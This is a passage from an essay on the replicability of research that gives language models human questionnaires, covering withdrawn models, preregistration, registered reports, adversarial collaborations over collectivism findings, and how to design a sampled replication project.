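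After a model is withdrawn, another team can still use the saved raw answers and the registered plan to check a study's scoring, exclusions and statistics, but it can't collect new answers from that model. Including some open-weight models helps, because anyone can keep a copy. A rerun should reproduce the average over many questions, but an exact match is too much to expect. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which one open model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different texts.

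A claim about Chinese models in general should also hold for later models. If it holds only for a version that no longer exists, it may be an accurate historical record, but it doesn't describe the models people use now.

The last objection to preregistration is that exploration is useful. Gelman and Loken, who described the garden of forking paths, wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before seeing the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this and recommend testing such discoveries on new data. Language models suit this approach unusually well. A researcher who notices that a model becomes more traditional when asked about food can write 50 new questions, register the prediction and test it within a week. Labelling the original discovery as exploratory does not make it less useful.

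### Registered reports and joint studies by opponents

Registered reports would help most with null results, which journals might otherwise reject. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language-processing journal that offered registered reports. Review can take months, and a company may replace a model in that time, so the plan would need a rule for choosing a substitute. For example, it could require the researchers to test the developer's closest successor to the original model, even if early reports suggest that the results won't support their hypothesis.

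In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The dispute over whether Chinese prompts make models more collectivist is a good candidate. Lu and colleagues could supply their original questions, and Sun and Wang could choose additional models and write further questions that both teams accept as measures of collectivism. Neither team could then dismiss the result by objecting to the other's questions. The plan should also specify how large a shift has to be to matter, since the teams might still disagree about that.

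### Designing a replication project

None of these remedies would tell us how much of the existing literature is sound. To estimate that, someone would have to list all the papers from some period that give models a human questionnaire, then try to replicate a random sample of them. The sample has to be fairly large. If half of the claims replicate, a sample of 25 gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a sample of 100 gives about 10. People not involved in running the replications should pick one main claim from each paper, so that the replicators can't choose easy targets.

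The project could then test each claim in three ways. The first test recalculates the result from the original answers, which catches errors in scoring and statistics. The second puts the same prompts to the same model, if it is still available, to see whether the answers repeat. The third uses current models, new wordings and new questions. A finding that passes the first two tests and fails the third was true of one model under one set of conditions, and papers often claim more than that. A combined replication rate would hide which tests the findings failed, so the project should report a rate for each test.

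AI could do much of the first test. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyze the data of 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They conclude that models can support such audits but can't replace expert judgment. Experts would still have to decide, for instance, whether a different result reflects an error in the paper or another defensible analysis.

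Many studies will probably fail the second test, as happened in software engineering. The project should count their claims as uncheckable and report how many there are. If it left them out, the replication rate would cover only the best-documented papers, which may well be more reliable than the rest.
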